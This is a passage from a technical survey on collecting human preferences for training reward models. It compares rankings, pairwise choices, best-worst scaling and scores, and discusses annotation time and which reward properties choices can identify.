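### How much one answer can tell

A list of $K$ replies has $K!$ possible orders, so a full ranking provides at most $\log_2 K!$ bits. This is 4.6 bits for four replies and 18.5 bits for nine, the shortest and longest of InstructGPT's lists. Judging every pair independently could provide up to one bit per pair, or 6 bits for four replies and 36 for nine. A ranking provides less because it can't contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six separate answers about four replies can form 64 patterns, but only 24 of them fit a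 ranking. With nine replies, only about one pattern in 190,000 fits a ranking.

Bits measure how many different answers are possible. To measure how much an answer narrows down the utilities, the analyst can use Fisher information again. Suppose the replies have nearly equal utilities and people choose according to Plackett–Luce. Picking the best of $m$ replies then adds $1 - 1/m$ to the total information about their utilities, so a pair adds 1/2. A full ranking amounts to a choice from $K$ replies, then from $K-1$, and so on down to two, which adds up to

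$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right) = K - \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right).$$

The total is 1.92 for four replies and 6.17 for nine, equivalent to 3.8 and 12.3 separate pairwise answers. With normally distributed noise, the equivalents are similar, at 3.6 and 10.9. In both cases, most of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine repeat information from the other pairs.

| Answer | Most bits ($K$ = 4, 9) | Pairs settled ($K$ = 4, 9) | Worth in separate pairs, near ties ($K$ = 4, 9) |
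|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 2.0, 3.2 | 3, 8 | 1.5, 1.8 |
| Best and worst | 3.6, 6.2 | 5, 15 | 3.6, 8.5 |
| Full ranking | 4.6, 18.5 | 6, 36 | 3.8, 12.3 |

Naming the best and the worst is called best-worst scaling. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explains that annotators usually see four items at a time because two choices then settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two open. By the measure in the last column, those two choices give 93% of the information in the full ranking. Lists of three or more also show which choices came from the same person, which helps detect that people differ.

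All these figures assume that the noise in a person's judgment is independent for each item on the list. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this assumption to get several independent answers from one ranking. A list of eight replies can be split into four pairs with no reply in common, so the noise in one pair doesn't affect the others. If the assumption held exactly, an analyst could put four copies of A and four copies of B on one list and get four independent comparisons of A with B. The paper warns that this advantage may be an artifact of Plackett–Luce, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently. The same worry applies when a language model writes several very similar replies to one prompt.

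Plackett–Luce also implies that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption can lead training methods to reward replies that people don't prefer, and that it hinders work on new query formats.

### Fitting a list whole or in pairs

After collecting rankings, the analyst can fit the full Plackett–Luce probability or split each ranking into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry. Developers face the same choice when they train a language model directly on lists. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the true weights of a linear reward, and that the full probability gives smaller errors once there are enough rankings. They checked this by simulating between 10 and 500 rankings of items with three random features. The full probability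 had the smaller error with lists of four, and the difference was larger with lists of nine.

The loss can be calculated exactly when replies have nearly equal utilities. Splitting rankings into pairs then takes about 6% more rankings with lists of four, and 14% more with lists of nine, to reach the same precision as analyzing them whole. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine therefore give as much information as 10.8 separate answers instead of 12.3. This loss is modest, but an analyst who treats the 36 pairs as independent will also report margins of error about 45% too narrow.

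For a limited number of rankings, however, Zhu and colleagues' guarantees favor splitting. Their upper bound on the error of the full-probability method grows in proportion to $K^2$, while their bound for splitting has no such factor. They attribute this difference to a loose proof for the full-probability method.

### Why earlier guarantees got worse with longer lists

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) found the same problem in three earlier analyses, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. The guaranteed limit on the error grew with the list length $K$, as $K^2$ in one analysis and as $K^3$ in the other two. Moving from pairs to lists of nine makes a $K^2$ limit about 20 times as large, even though a ranking of nine includes the answer to every pair in it. Because these limits are only upper bounds on the error, they don't show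 that longer lists do harm, but they left developers without a proof that longer lists help.

Lee and colleagues obtained such a proof by choosing which replies go on each list. They assume a linear reward with $d$ weights. In each round a prompt arrives, the algorithm selects a set $S$ of up to $K$ replies, and a person ranks them. For any two replies $a$ and $b$ with feature difference $\Delta$, the algorithm computes the uncertainty

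$$U(a,b) = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the current estimate of the chance that $a$ beats $b$, and $H$ adds up the information from all earlier rounds. This is the Fisher information from the comparison, weighed against what earlier rankings have already supplied. The algorithm starts with the most uncertain pair. It then adds the reply that most increases

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subset S} U(a,b),$$

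and continues until the list is full or every further reply would lower $f(S)$.

This rule leads to a guarantee that improves with list length. The guarantee depends on the uncertainty of one pair, the best reply and the one the fitted model would pick. For a list of two replies, $f$ is half the pair's uncertainty. The algorithm starts with the most uncertain pair and never lowers $f$ as it extends the list, so the uncertainty of the pair that matters is at most $2f(S)$. Ranking $S$ also removes uncertainty in proportion to $|S|\,f(S)$, and the total removed over all rounds can't be much more than $d$, because there are only $d$ weights to learn. With longer lists, $f(S)$ therefore has to shrink sooner. After $T$ rankings of $K$ replies, the expected loss in reward is at most of order $d/\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that fades faster.

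Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. Ignoring constants, their algorithm needs a quarter as many rankings with lists of eight as with pairs to guarantee the same loss, and the lower limit would allow a reduction to one sixteenth.

In their simulations with five features and 100 candidate replies per prompt, the loss after 200 rounds fell as the lists grew from two replies to ten. With lists of five, the algorithm's loss was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for random lists of five and 0.13 to 0.14 for a pairwise method. The advantage was smaller on NECTAR, a dataset with seven replies to each question. With lists of three, the algorithm's loss was 0.17, compared with 0.21 for both random lists of three and the pairwise method, so the third reply helped only when the algorithm chose the list. The rankings in these experiments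 didn't come from people. The researchers generated them from a reward model's scores, which they treated as the true rewards. A ranking of ten replies counted as one query, the same as a pair.

In the simulation, splitting the rankings into pairs gave a loss of 0.02, and using the full probability gave 0.04. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared the two methods on the same rankings. Lee and colleagues' full-probability version has to average over possible rankings each time it selects a list, and they attribute its higher loss to errors in approximating that average.

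### The whole order or only the winner

A person can name the best of several replies without ranking the rest. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, calculated how many more questions an analyst needs to recover the order of all the items from winners alone than from full rankings. In both cases, the analyst shows the same $k$ items every time. The noise can follow any of a broad family of distributions, including the normal and Gumbel, with variance at most $V$.

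A less strict goal is an $\varepsilon$-accurate ranking, which puts two items in the wrong order only when their utilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the analyst may swap items with utilities 1.0 and 1.3 but must correctly order items with utilities 1.0 and 1.6. This avoids asking thousands of questions to order items that are nearly tied. Standard measures of ranking error, by contrast, count every swapped pair equally, however much the utilities differ.

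With full rankings, the number of questions needed is of order

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method does better in the worst case. The number of items affects this only through a logarithm, because every ranking includes a fresh result for every pair. Their algorithm records how often each item ranks above each other item. It stops when all these frequencies are precise enough to reveal any utility gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and then returns an order that agrees with every clear majority.

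With winners only, the number becomes

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the chance that the least successful item wins. This is again the best possible rate in the worst case. The analyst can now tell two items apart only by how often each one wins. Under Plackett–Luce, for example, the utility gap is $\ln(P_i/P_j)$, and nobody can estimate that ratio before both items have won several times. For three items with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the last one wins 9% of the time, so the second formula is 11 times the first. For nine items spaced one unit apart, the last one wins about once in 4,700 questions. Even when all items are nearly tied, $P_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/k$, so the factor is at least the number of items.

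Much of this data is needed to order the worst items, which matters little to someone who only wants a good reply. Alovisetti and colleagues point out that Saha and Gopalan had earlier reported needing much less data because they measured gaps in $e^{u}$ instead of $u$. When two items have very low utilities, $e^u$ is close to zero for both, so swapping them counts as only a small error. Always showing the full set also increases the amount of data needed. An analyst who could remove the frequent winners and ask about the rest would learn about the other items much sooner. Alovisetti and colleagues leave the choice of subsets to future work.

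### Training on the best of many replies

To build training data, developers often have a language model write $N$ replies to a prompt and a judge pick the best. They then pair the best reply with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume the judge never makes a mistake, so the only randomness is in which replies the language model writes.

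The simplest version pairs the winner with a reply drawn separately. Let $F$ be the share of the model's ordinary replies that are no better than a given reply. That reply wins only if the other $N-1$ all fall below it, which has a probability of about $F^{N-1}$ when no single reply is very common. Bradley–Terry then assigns it a score of about

$$(N-1)\ln F + \text{constant}.$$

The scores put all replies in the right order, but the gaps between them depend on $N$ and on what else the model tends to write. For the same two replies, one better than 90% of the others and one at the median, the gap is 0.59 when $N = 2$ and 8.8 when $N = 16$. When the rejected reply comes from the same $N$ replies, as it usually does in practice, the better reply always wins, and the fitted gaps grow without limit unless the analyst restricts the scores. With that restriction, the gaps approach those from separately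 drawn replies as $N$ increases.

Larger gaps make the order easier to learn, because a small estimation error is less likely to reverse a pair. But with large $N$, the winner is almost always one of the model's best replies, so few comparisons show how mediocre replies rank against each other. In a simulation, larger $N$ gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N = 2$ was at least as good as any larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

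Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, with another reward model as the judge, and found that 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. Counting each finished pair as one label, they conclude that developers should choose a large $N$ when human labels are scarce. They estimate that a tournament finds the best of $N$ in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. Every reply except the winner has to lose once, so a knockout takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 when $N = 16$. A human judge would have to read about 32,800 replies and make about 30,700 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs, against about 16,400 replies and 8,192 comparisons for the 8,192 pairs. The larger $N$ therefore saves labeling work only if picking the best of 16 is quick, as it might be with images. Each knockout would also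 produce 14 other pairwise answers, which this kind of dataset discards.

Under the scoring formula, the gap between two replies' scores grows when more of the model's ordinary replies fall between them in quality. A developer can therefore also try to improve the data by changing the mix of candidates to separate the replies that matter most. On a safety dataset used to tell harmful replies from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they included more low-scoring candidates and dropped substantially with more high-scoring ones.

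### Adding strength or scores

Instead of showing more replies, a developer can collect more information about each comparison. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of how strong a preference is, such as a quick answer or agreement among annotators. Their method ranks the comparisons themselves. It sorts one person's comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits a Plackett–Luce model in which the utility gap of each comparison plays the role of an item's utility. A fixed gap of zero goes at the end of the list. For two comparisons with gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first of them stronger, the probability of the list is

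$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The fit therefore tends to make the gaps positive and to give the stronger preference the larger gap. With only one comparison on the list, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Sorting each person's answers separately matters because a slow reader's quick answer may take longer than a fast reader's hesitant one.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged every comparison. When they used agreement among the four to measure how strong a preference was, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and the method matched the usual one with about 30% fewer pairs. Real response times didn't help, possibly because they included time spent answering other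 questions about each pair. Asking annotators whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement, the only signal that clearly worked, requires several people to judge each pair, so a developer with one judgment per pair would have to pay for more.

Accurate scores provide still more detail. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) had a language model score eight solutions to each of 450 mathematics problems from 0 to 1, then used the scores to build pairs for DPO. They prove that with $K$ solutions per problem, learning from scores takes on the order of $K$ observations per problem, while recovering the order from sampled pairs takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$. For eight solutions, they estimate that sampled pairs require about 24 times as many observations as scores.

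Most of that advantage comes from comparing scoring against an inefficient way of choosing pairs. The proof assumes that the scores are exact. If pairwise answers are equally exact, sorting eight solutions takes at most 16 comparisons, so eight scores would save at most half the questions. In their experiment, Mohsin and colleagues used 5,830 pairs, while comparing every original solution with every other would have taken 12,600. Training raised the models' accuracy at choosing a suitable way to solve a problem from 35–46% to 68–78%. But a language model produced all the scores, so the experiment can't show whether people could supply scores that precise.

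### How long people take and how consistent they are

The theory so far treats a ranking of nine replies as one question, but it takes a person longer to answer than a comparison of two. People can also answer less reliably when a question is difficult.

#### Ratings and comparisons

Comparing two items is sometimes faster than rating one. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. At those speeds, five comparisons for each of 1,000 paintings take about 15 hours, and five ratings for each take 38 hours. Ten comparisons per painting, which gave comparable performance, take 30 hours, 21% less than the ratings. The researchers removed one of seven participants for losing interest during comparisons and two of seven during ratings. That is far too few people to establish which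 format is more tiring.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), however, found no significant time advantage for comparisons. Its eight participants rated how well captions described images or compared captions. A rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and a comparison required roughly twice as much reading.

The design of a rating form also matters. *Baby Bear* (2024) tested several forms by having ten people judge the sentiment of each review. A single slider and a single scale with fixed steps gave the most consistent rankings, and the slider was the fastest overall. A badly designed rating form could therefore make comparisons look better than they are.

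#### Best-worst choices

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to ask people how positive or negative various terms are. For $N$ terms, $3N$ best-worst answers were as reliable as $10N$ ratings. They measured reliability by splitting the answers in half and checking how well the results from each half agreed.

Best-worst choices took 70% fewer answers than ratings, but each answer covered four terms, so people read $12N$ terms in total, counting repeats, compared with $10N$ for ratings. Reading a word or short phrase takes almost no time, so fewer answers probably mean less work. If people were judging chatbot replies of several paragraphs, the same numbers would give best-worst choices no advantage in reading time.

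#### Long replies

Reading takes up most of the time when replies are long. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent an average of 419 seconds choosing between two long replies to a difficult prompt. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to 455 seconds, an increase of only 9%. The researchers used the marks to construct extra training pairs, for an average of 10.4 pairs per comparison. Annotators didn't separately judge these extra pairs, but the timings suggest that further questions take little extra time once someone has read the text.

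#### Consistency

People often change their minds about which reply is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 pairwise judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If the two judgments of each pair were independent and every pair were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that people chose the reply they usually prefer 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A judgment that is wrong 20% of the time gives at most 0.28 bits of information about which reply someone prefers, compared with one bit for a judgment that is always right.

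Rankings contain such errors too, possibly more of them, since someone sorting nine replies has to remember what each one said. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from decision research to have people compare no more than seven options at once, a limit that InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded.

### Does a list still win per minute?

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to testing this with people. Ten experts each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with a pairwise tool and 21 minutes with a tool for comparing whole groups. The group tool led to better results for seven of the ten. The experts rated it more efficient and more useful, but found the pairwise tool easier to use. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would have a 17% chance of winning at least seven out of ten. From the study's description, the pairwise session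 also appears to have come first, so practice may have improved the results with the group tool. That tool had its own interactive display, so its results don't show how well people do with a plain ranked list.

None of these studies timed people while they ranked four to nine chatbot replies, so the answer for RLHF has to rest partly on arithmetic. Let $r$ be the time it takes to read one reply and $c$ the time it takes to compare two replies after reading them. A separate pair takes $2r + c$. Sorting four replies takes up to 5 comparisons and sorting nine takes up to 19, even with the most efficient methods, so the rankings take $4r + 5c$ and $9r + 19c$. Divided by the 3.8 and 12.3 pairs that they are worth near ties, the times are

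$$1.0\,r + 1.3\,c \quad\text{for four replies,}\qquad 0.7\,r + 1.5\,c \quad\text{for nine.}$$

Ranking a list saves reading time because each reply is used in several comparisons, but it takes more comparisons to get the same information. If reading takes nearly all the time, ranking four replies gives 1.9 times as much information per minute as comparing separate pairs, and ranking nine gives 2.7 times as much. A list of four loses this advantage when one comparison takes more than about three times as long as reading a reply, and a list of nine loses it above about 2.4 times. Lists should therefore be better for long replies, while separate pairs can be better for single words or small images.

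The calculation assumes that people judge as carefully in a long list as in a pair. Information falls with the square of the noise, so a 39% increase in noise would cancel the largest possible advantage of a list of four, and a 66% increase would cancel that of a list of nine. The calculation also ignores the variety of prompts, which matters for a reward model that has to work on many subjects. Twelve separate pairs can cover twelve prompts, while a ranking of nine replies covers only one. Ranking about four long replies, or naming the best and worst of them, probably uses people's time better than separate pairs. The case for lists of nine is weaker because it depends on people staying accurate through a much harder task.

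## What can choices reveal beyond the order?

Some facts about a person's utilities never show up in their choices, however many comparisons they make. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Suppose one person has stable utilities and answers as many questions as the analyst likes. (Pooling answers from many people raises further problems.)

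### Constants and scale

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes nothing. With language models, more remains open. Annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt, so the analyst can add a different constant $C(x)$ for each prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x).$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the constants can be any function of the prompt. Suppose two replies to a medical question score 5 and 4, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and 0. Scores of 101 and 100 for the poems would fit the comparisons equally well, so the data don't show that the medical replies are better than the poems. The network still produces some constant for each prompt, but that constant comes from how developers built and trained the network, not from anyone's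 preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score therefore can't be read as the probability that a reply is good. A developer who wants to block every reply below a safety threshold needs an extra calibration step.

The scale of the utilities is also open. To see why, add a noise level $T$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{T}\right).$$

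Doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every utility gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that someone who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time would then judge it correctly 75% of the time. A person with strong preferences and unsteady judgment can therefore give the same answers as a person with mild preferences and steady judgment. Bradley–Terry sets $T=1$, so it measures utilities in units of the person's own noise.

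### What errors reveal

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about their utilities than one who does. Without errors, someone with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and someone with utilities 200, 1 and 0 give the same answer to every comparison. With Bradley–Terry noise, the first person chooses the top item over the middle one 73% of the time, and the second person practically always does. The analyst can turn a win frequency $p$ into a utility gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as in the earlier example of seven wins out of ten.

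Gaps in utility can also reveal the order of two options that were never compared directly. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, someone weakly prefers A to B and strongly prefers A to C, which implies that B has a higher utility than C. Error-free answers to the same two questions would leave the order of B and C unknown.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for an agent that earns a reward at each step of a task. A person compares stretches of the agent's behavior by their total reward. If the answers contain a known level of Bradley–Terry noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. They fix even the zero point, because the person can compare a step with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero. Error-free answers never determine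 the scale, and in some environments they can't distinguish the rewards from any increasing transformation of them that keeps zero at zero.

In other environments, choices reveal more than the order because the person compares sums of rewards. Preferring one step of type A to two of type B shows that A is worth more than twice as much as B, if later rewards count about as much as earlier ones. Similarly, under a linear reward model, preferring a reply with one source to a reply with three bullet points shows that the weight on sources is more than three times the weight on bullets. Error-free choices determine only the order when every item has its own free utility, but enough of them can also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps when items share weights.

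Recovering gaps from error rates works only if the analyst assumes the right noise. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D 99.9% of the time. The gap between C and D is 6.9 times the gap between A and B under Bradley–Terry, but 5.0 times under Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise. Further comparisons can in principle show which model is right, but the two models' predictions are close. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%.

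The formula also needs a frequency, but most datasets for training language models contain only one judgment per pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a frequency can't be worked out from a single answer. If each pair had its own free gap, one answer would push the estimate to infinity, as happened with the drivers who always came last. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a smooth shared function helps prevent this. It gives similar pairs similar gaps, so conflicting answers about similar pairs work somewhat like repeated answers about one pair. A reward model's estimated gaps therefore depend heavily on which replies the network treats as similar. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, the gaps learned by a Bradley–Terry network correlated with the true ones, but a method that also used response times recovered them better.

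### Links between items

The comparison graph links two items whenever someone has compared them. Suppose a person compares A with B and C with D, and the choice frequencies imply utility gaps of 1 and 2. Utilities of 1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D fit perfectly, but the fit is just as good after adding any constant, such as 100, to both C and D. Each unconnected part of the graph has its own arbitrary constant, so the analyst can't tell whether A is better than C. Comparing one item from each part, often enough to estimate the choice frequency, removes the extra constant.

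The prompt constants are an example of this. When people compare only replies to the same prompt, each prompt is a separate part of the graph. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as replies, because each reply appears in one pair. If each reply's utility were fitted separately, no pair would be connected to any other. A shared function connects them by assuming that the same features matter everywhere. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in the data supports comparing a poem's score with a program's.

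Sun and colleagues tried the direct remedy of comparing replies to different prompts. Reward models trained on these pairs chose better replies than those trained on pairs from the same prompt, especially when the replies to each prompt were similar in quality. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can sensibly judge a recipe against an answer about tax law.

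### Features that never differ

In a linear reward model, a comparison depends only on the differences between the two replies' features. The data can therefore determine only the combinations of weights that affect the comparisons, as Liu and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a feature has the same value in both replies of every pair, it cancels and its weight can be anything.

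A similar problem arises when two features always change together, because the choices then reveal only the sum of their weights. This happened in Li and Xu's four-item example when "both" was compared with "neither". It matters when the language model writes replies that have one feature without the other. If long replies always cited sources in the training pairs and short ones never did, a combined weight of 2 could belong entirely to length or entirely to citations. A long reply without sources would score 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. To separate the weights, a developer has to collect pairs in which only one feature changes.

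A feature of the prompt cancels too if it only adds to the score, but it can still affect which reply wins. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a reader who wants summaries to be more concise than creative writing. If $z$ is a reply's conciseness and $\gamma$ is the ideal for the task, the score might be $-(z-\gamma)^2$. The gap between two replies is then

$$(z-z')\,(2\gamma-z-z').$$

$\gamma$ remains in the formula even though both replies answer the same prompt, so comparisons can reveal the ideal for each kind of task. The network needs comparisons from both kinds of task to learn each ideal.

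### When is the missing information harmless?

Several reward functions may fit even unlimited data of a given kind. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all of those functions lead to the same result. The same ambiguity can therefore be harmless for one use and serious for another.

| Use | A constant is added for each prompt | All utilities are multiplied by one factor | Gaps change but the order within each prompt stays the same |
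|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several replies | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Train with a penalty for leaving the starting model | No effect | No effect if the penalty weight changes by the same factor | The trained model changes |
| Choose between a safe option and a gamble | No effect | No effect | The choice can change |
| Choose between models that do well on different prompts | No effect | No effect | The choice can change |
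| Block replies below a fixed score | Different replies can be blocked | No effect if the threshold changes by the same factor | Different replies can be blocked |

The first two columns cover what Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined when its assumptions hold and people compare replies within each prompt. The third column covers what error-free choices can also leave undetermined.

#### The case for learning only the order

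Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the order of replies. If the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one, $\hat r = h(r)$, the reply with the highest learned reward also has the highest true reward. They conclude that Bradley–Terry is just one way to get a usable score. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that looks at a single reply and predicts whether it won its comparison.

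The researchers compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models again supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors to 5–38% of them. Each fitted reward model was then used to select the reply it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally selected better replies than Bradley–Terry did, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

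This is good evidence for using a classifier to pick the best of several replies. But any increasing transformation of its scores leaves that pick unchanged, so the test couldn't detect distorted gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because training a separate language model for each run would have taken too much computing power. They also say that transforming the reward "won't affect optimization results", which isn't true of the usual penalized training.

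#### Training depends on the gaps

In the ideal result of penalized training, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the utility of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same constant to the utility of every reply to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Changing the gaps between utilities does change the probabilities, even when the ranking stays the same. If two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the better reply gets 73% of the probability when the utilities are 1 and 0, and 95% when they are 3 and 0.

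A developer can remove this particular difference by raising $\beta$ to 3 in the second case. With three replies, changing $\beta$ may not be enough. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while utilities of 2, 1.9 and 0 give 49%, 44% and 7%. Changing $\beta$ multiplies both gaps between utilities by the same factor, so it can't turn one set of probabilities into the other.

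The gaps matter less as the penalty gets weaker. For one family of reward transformations, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the divergence between the resulting models shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. In the two-reply example, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the better reply more than 99.99% of the probability with either gap. Sun and colleagues' argument is therefore nearly right when the penalty is very weak. But the penalty guards against errors in the reward model, so a developer can't simply remove it.

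Even if only the final ranking matters, the gaps affect how long training takes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025) studied policy-gradient training, the usual method, which adjusts the language model in small steps according to the rewards of its own replies. If the likely replies all have nearly equal rewards, the language model has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a set amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards across the language model's replies. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

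They also construct a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly but trains a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because scores are limited to between −1 and 1, and a reward model can use most of that range to separate replies that the language model hardly ever writes, leaving the likely ones nearly tied. This second result assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each reply, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general point. In some, training on a substitute reward with more variance worked better than training on the true reward.

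#### Are Bradley–Terry's gaps the right ones?

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, question whether developers should train on Bradley–Terry gaps even when they are accurate. Suppose one reply beats a good reference reply 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. The gap between the two is 2.3, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by ten, although a person would hardly notice the improvement. Wang and colleagues replace the reward with

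$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference. The ranking stays the same, but the odds now rise by only about 1%. Subtracting the reference reply's score removes the arbitrary prompt constant, which would otherwise affect the result because the transformation isn't linear.

The transformation also changes the result of adding two rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on both counts, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total because strength on one count makes up for weakness on the other. The transformed rewards favor the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8. Raw sums also depend on the noise in each dataset. If people judge harmlessness twice as noisily, its reward gaps are halved, so it counts half as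 much in the total.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed rewards produced larger improvements for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Other language models, including one trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, judged the results, so this doesn't show that people would see the same benefit.

The best transformation also depends on how developers will use the model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers the case where a language model writes $k$ replies and only the best counts. Training for this use has the same ideal result as ordinary penalized training on a particular increasing transformation of the reward. Two developers with the same ranking and utilities can therefore have good reasons to train on different gaps.

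#### Gambles and trade-offs

The order is also insufficient when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always gives the middle result or a risky one that gives the best result 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time. If the best, middle and worst results have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the risky action is better, with an average utility of 1.8 compared with 1 for the safe action. If the middle result has a utility of 1.9 instead, the safe action is better, even though the order of the results is the same.

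This is why Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best behavior in environments with random outcomes. Most other kinds of data they study, including noisy comparisons and expert demonstrations, are enough to identify it. But those results apply to a fixed environment. If developers learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment and use it in another, the rewards can be almost arbitrary wherever the two environments behave differently. Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behavior constrain the rewards more, but they still can't determine rewards for steps that were impossible in the first environment.

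Whitfill and Slocum extend the argument to trade-offs between prompts. Imagine two language models, one that answers a medical question better and one that writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their error-free comparisons are identical, yet they prefer different models, so no training method that uses only those comparisons can satisfy both. Such trade-offs wouldn't arise if a network could improve every reply independently, but they do arise in real training. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's DPO runs, the loss on 27% of validation prompts ended up higher than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

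The proof doesn't apply if people's answers follow Bradley–Terry with the same noise level for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that choosing between models requires knowing utilities only up to one common scale and a constant for each prompt, which is exactly what Bradley–Terry can recover. Their case against Bradley–Terry therefore depends on whether choice frequencies measure importance. In their example, people might prefer the corrected version nearly 100% of the time whether the correction fixes an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry would give both corrections about the same value. The objection is serious because people can easily notice a difference that matters little.

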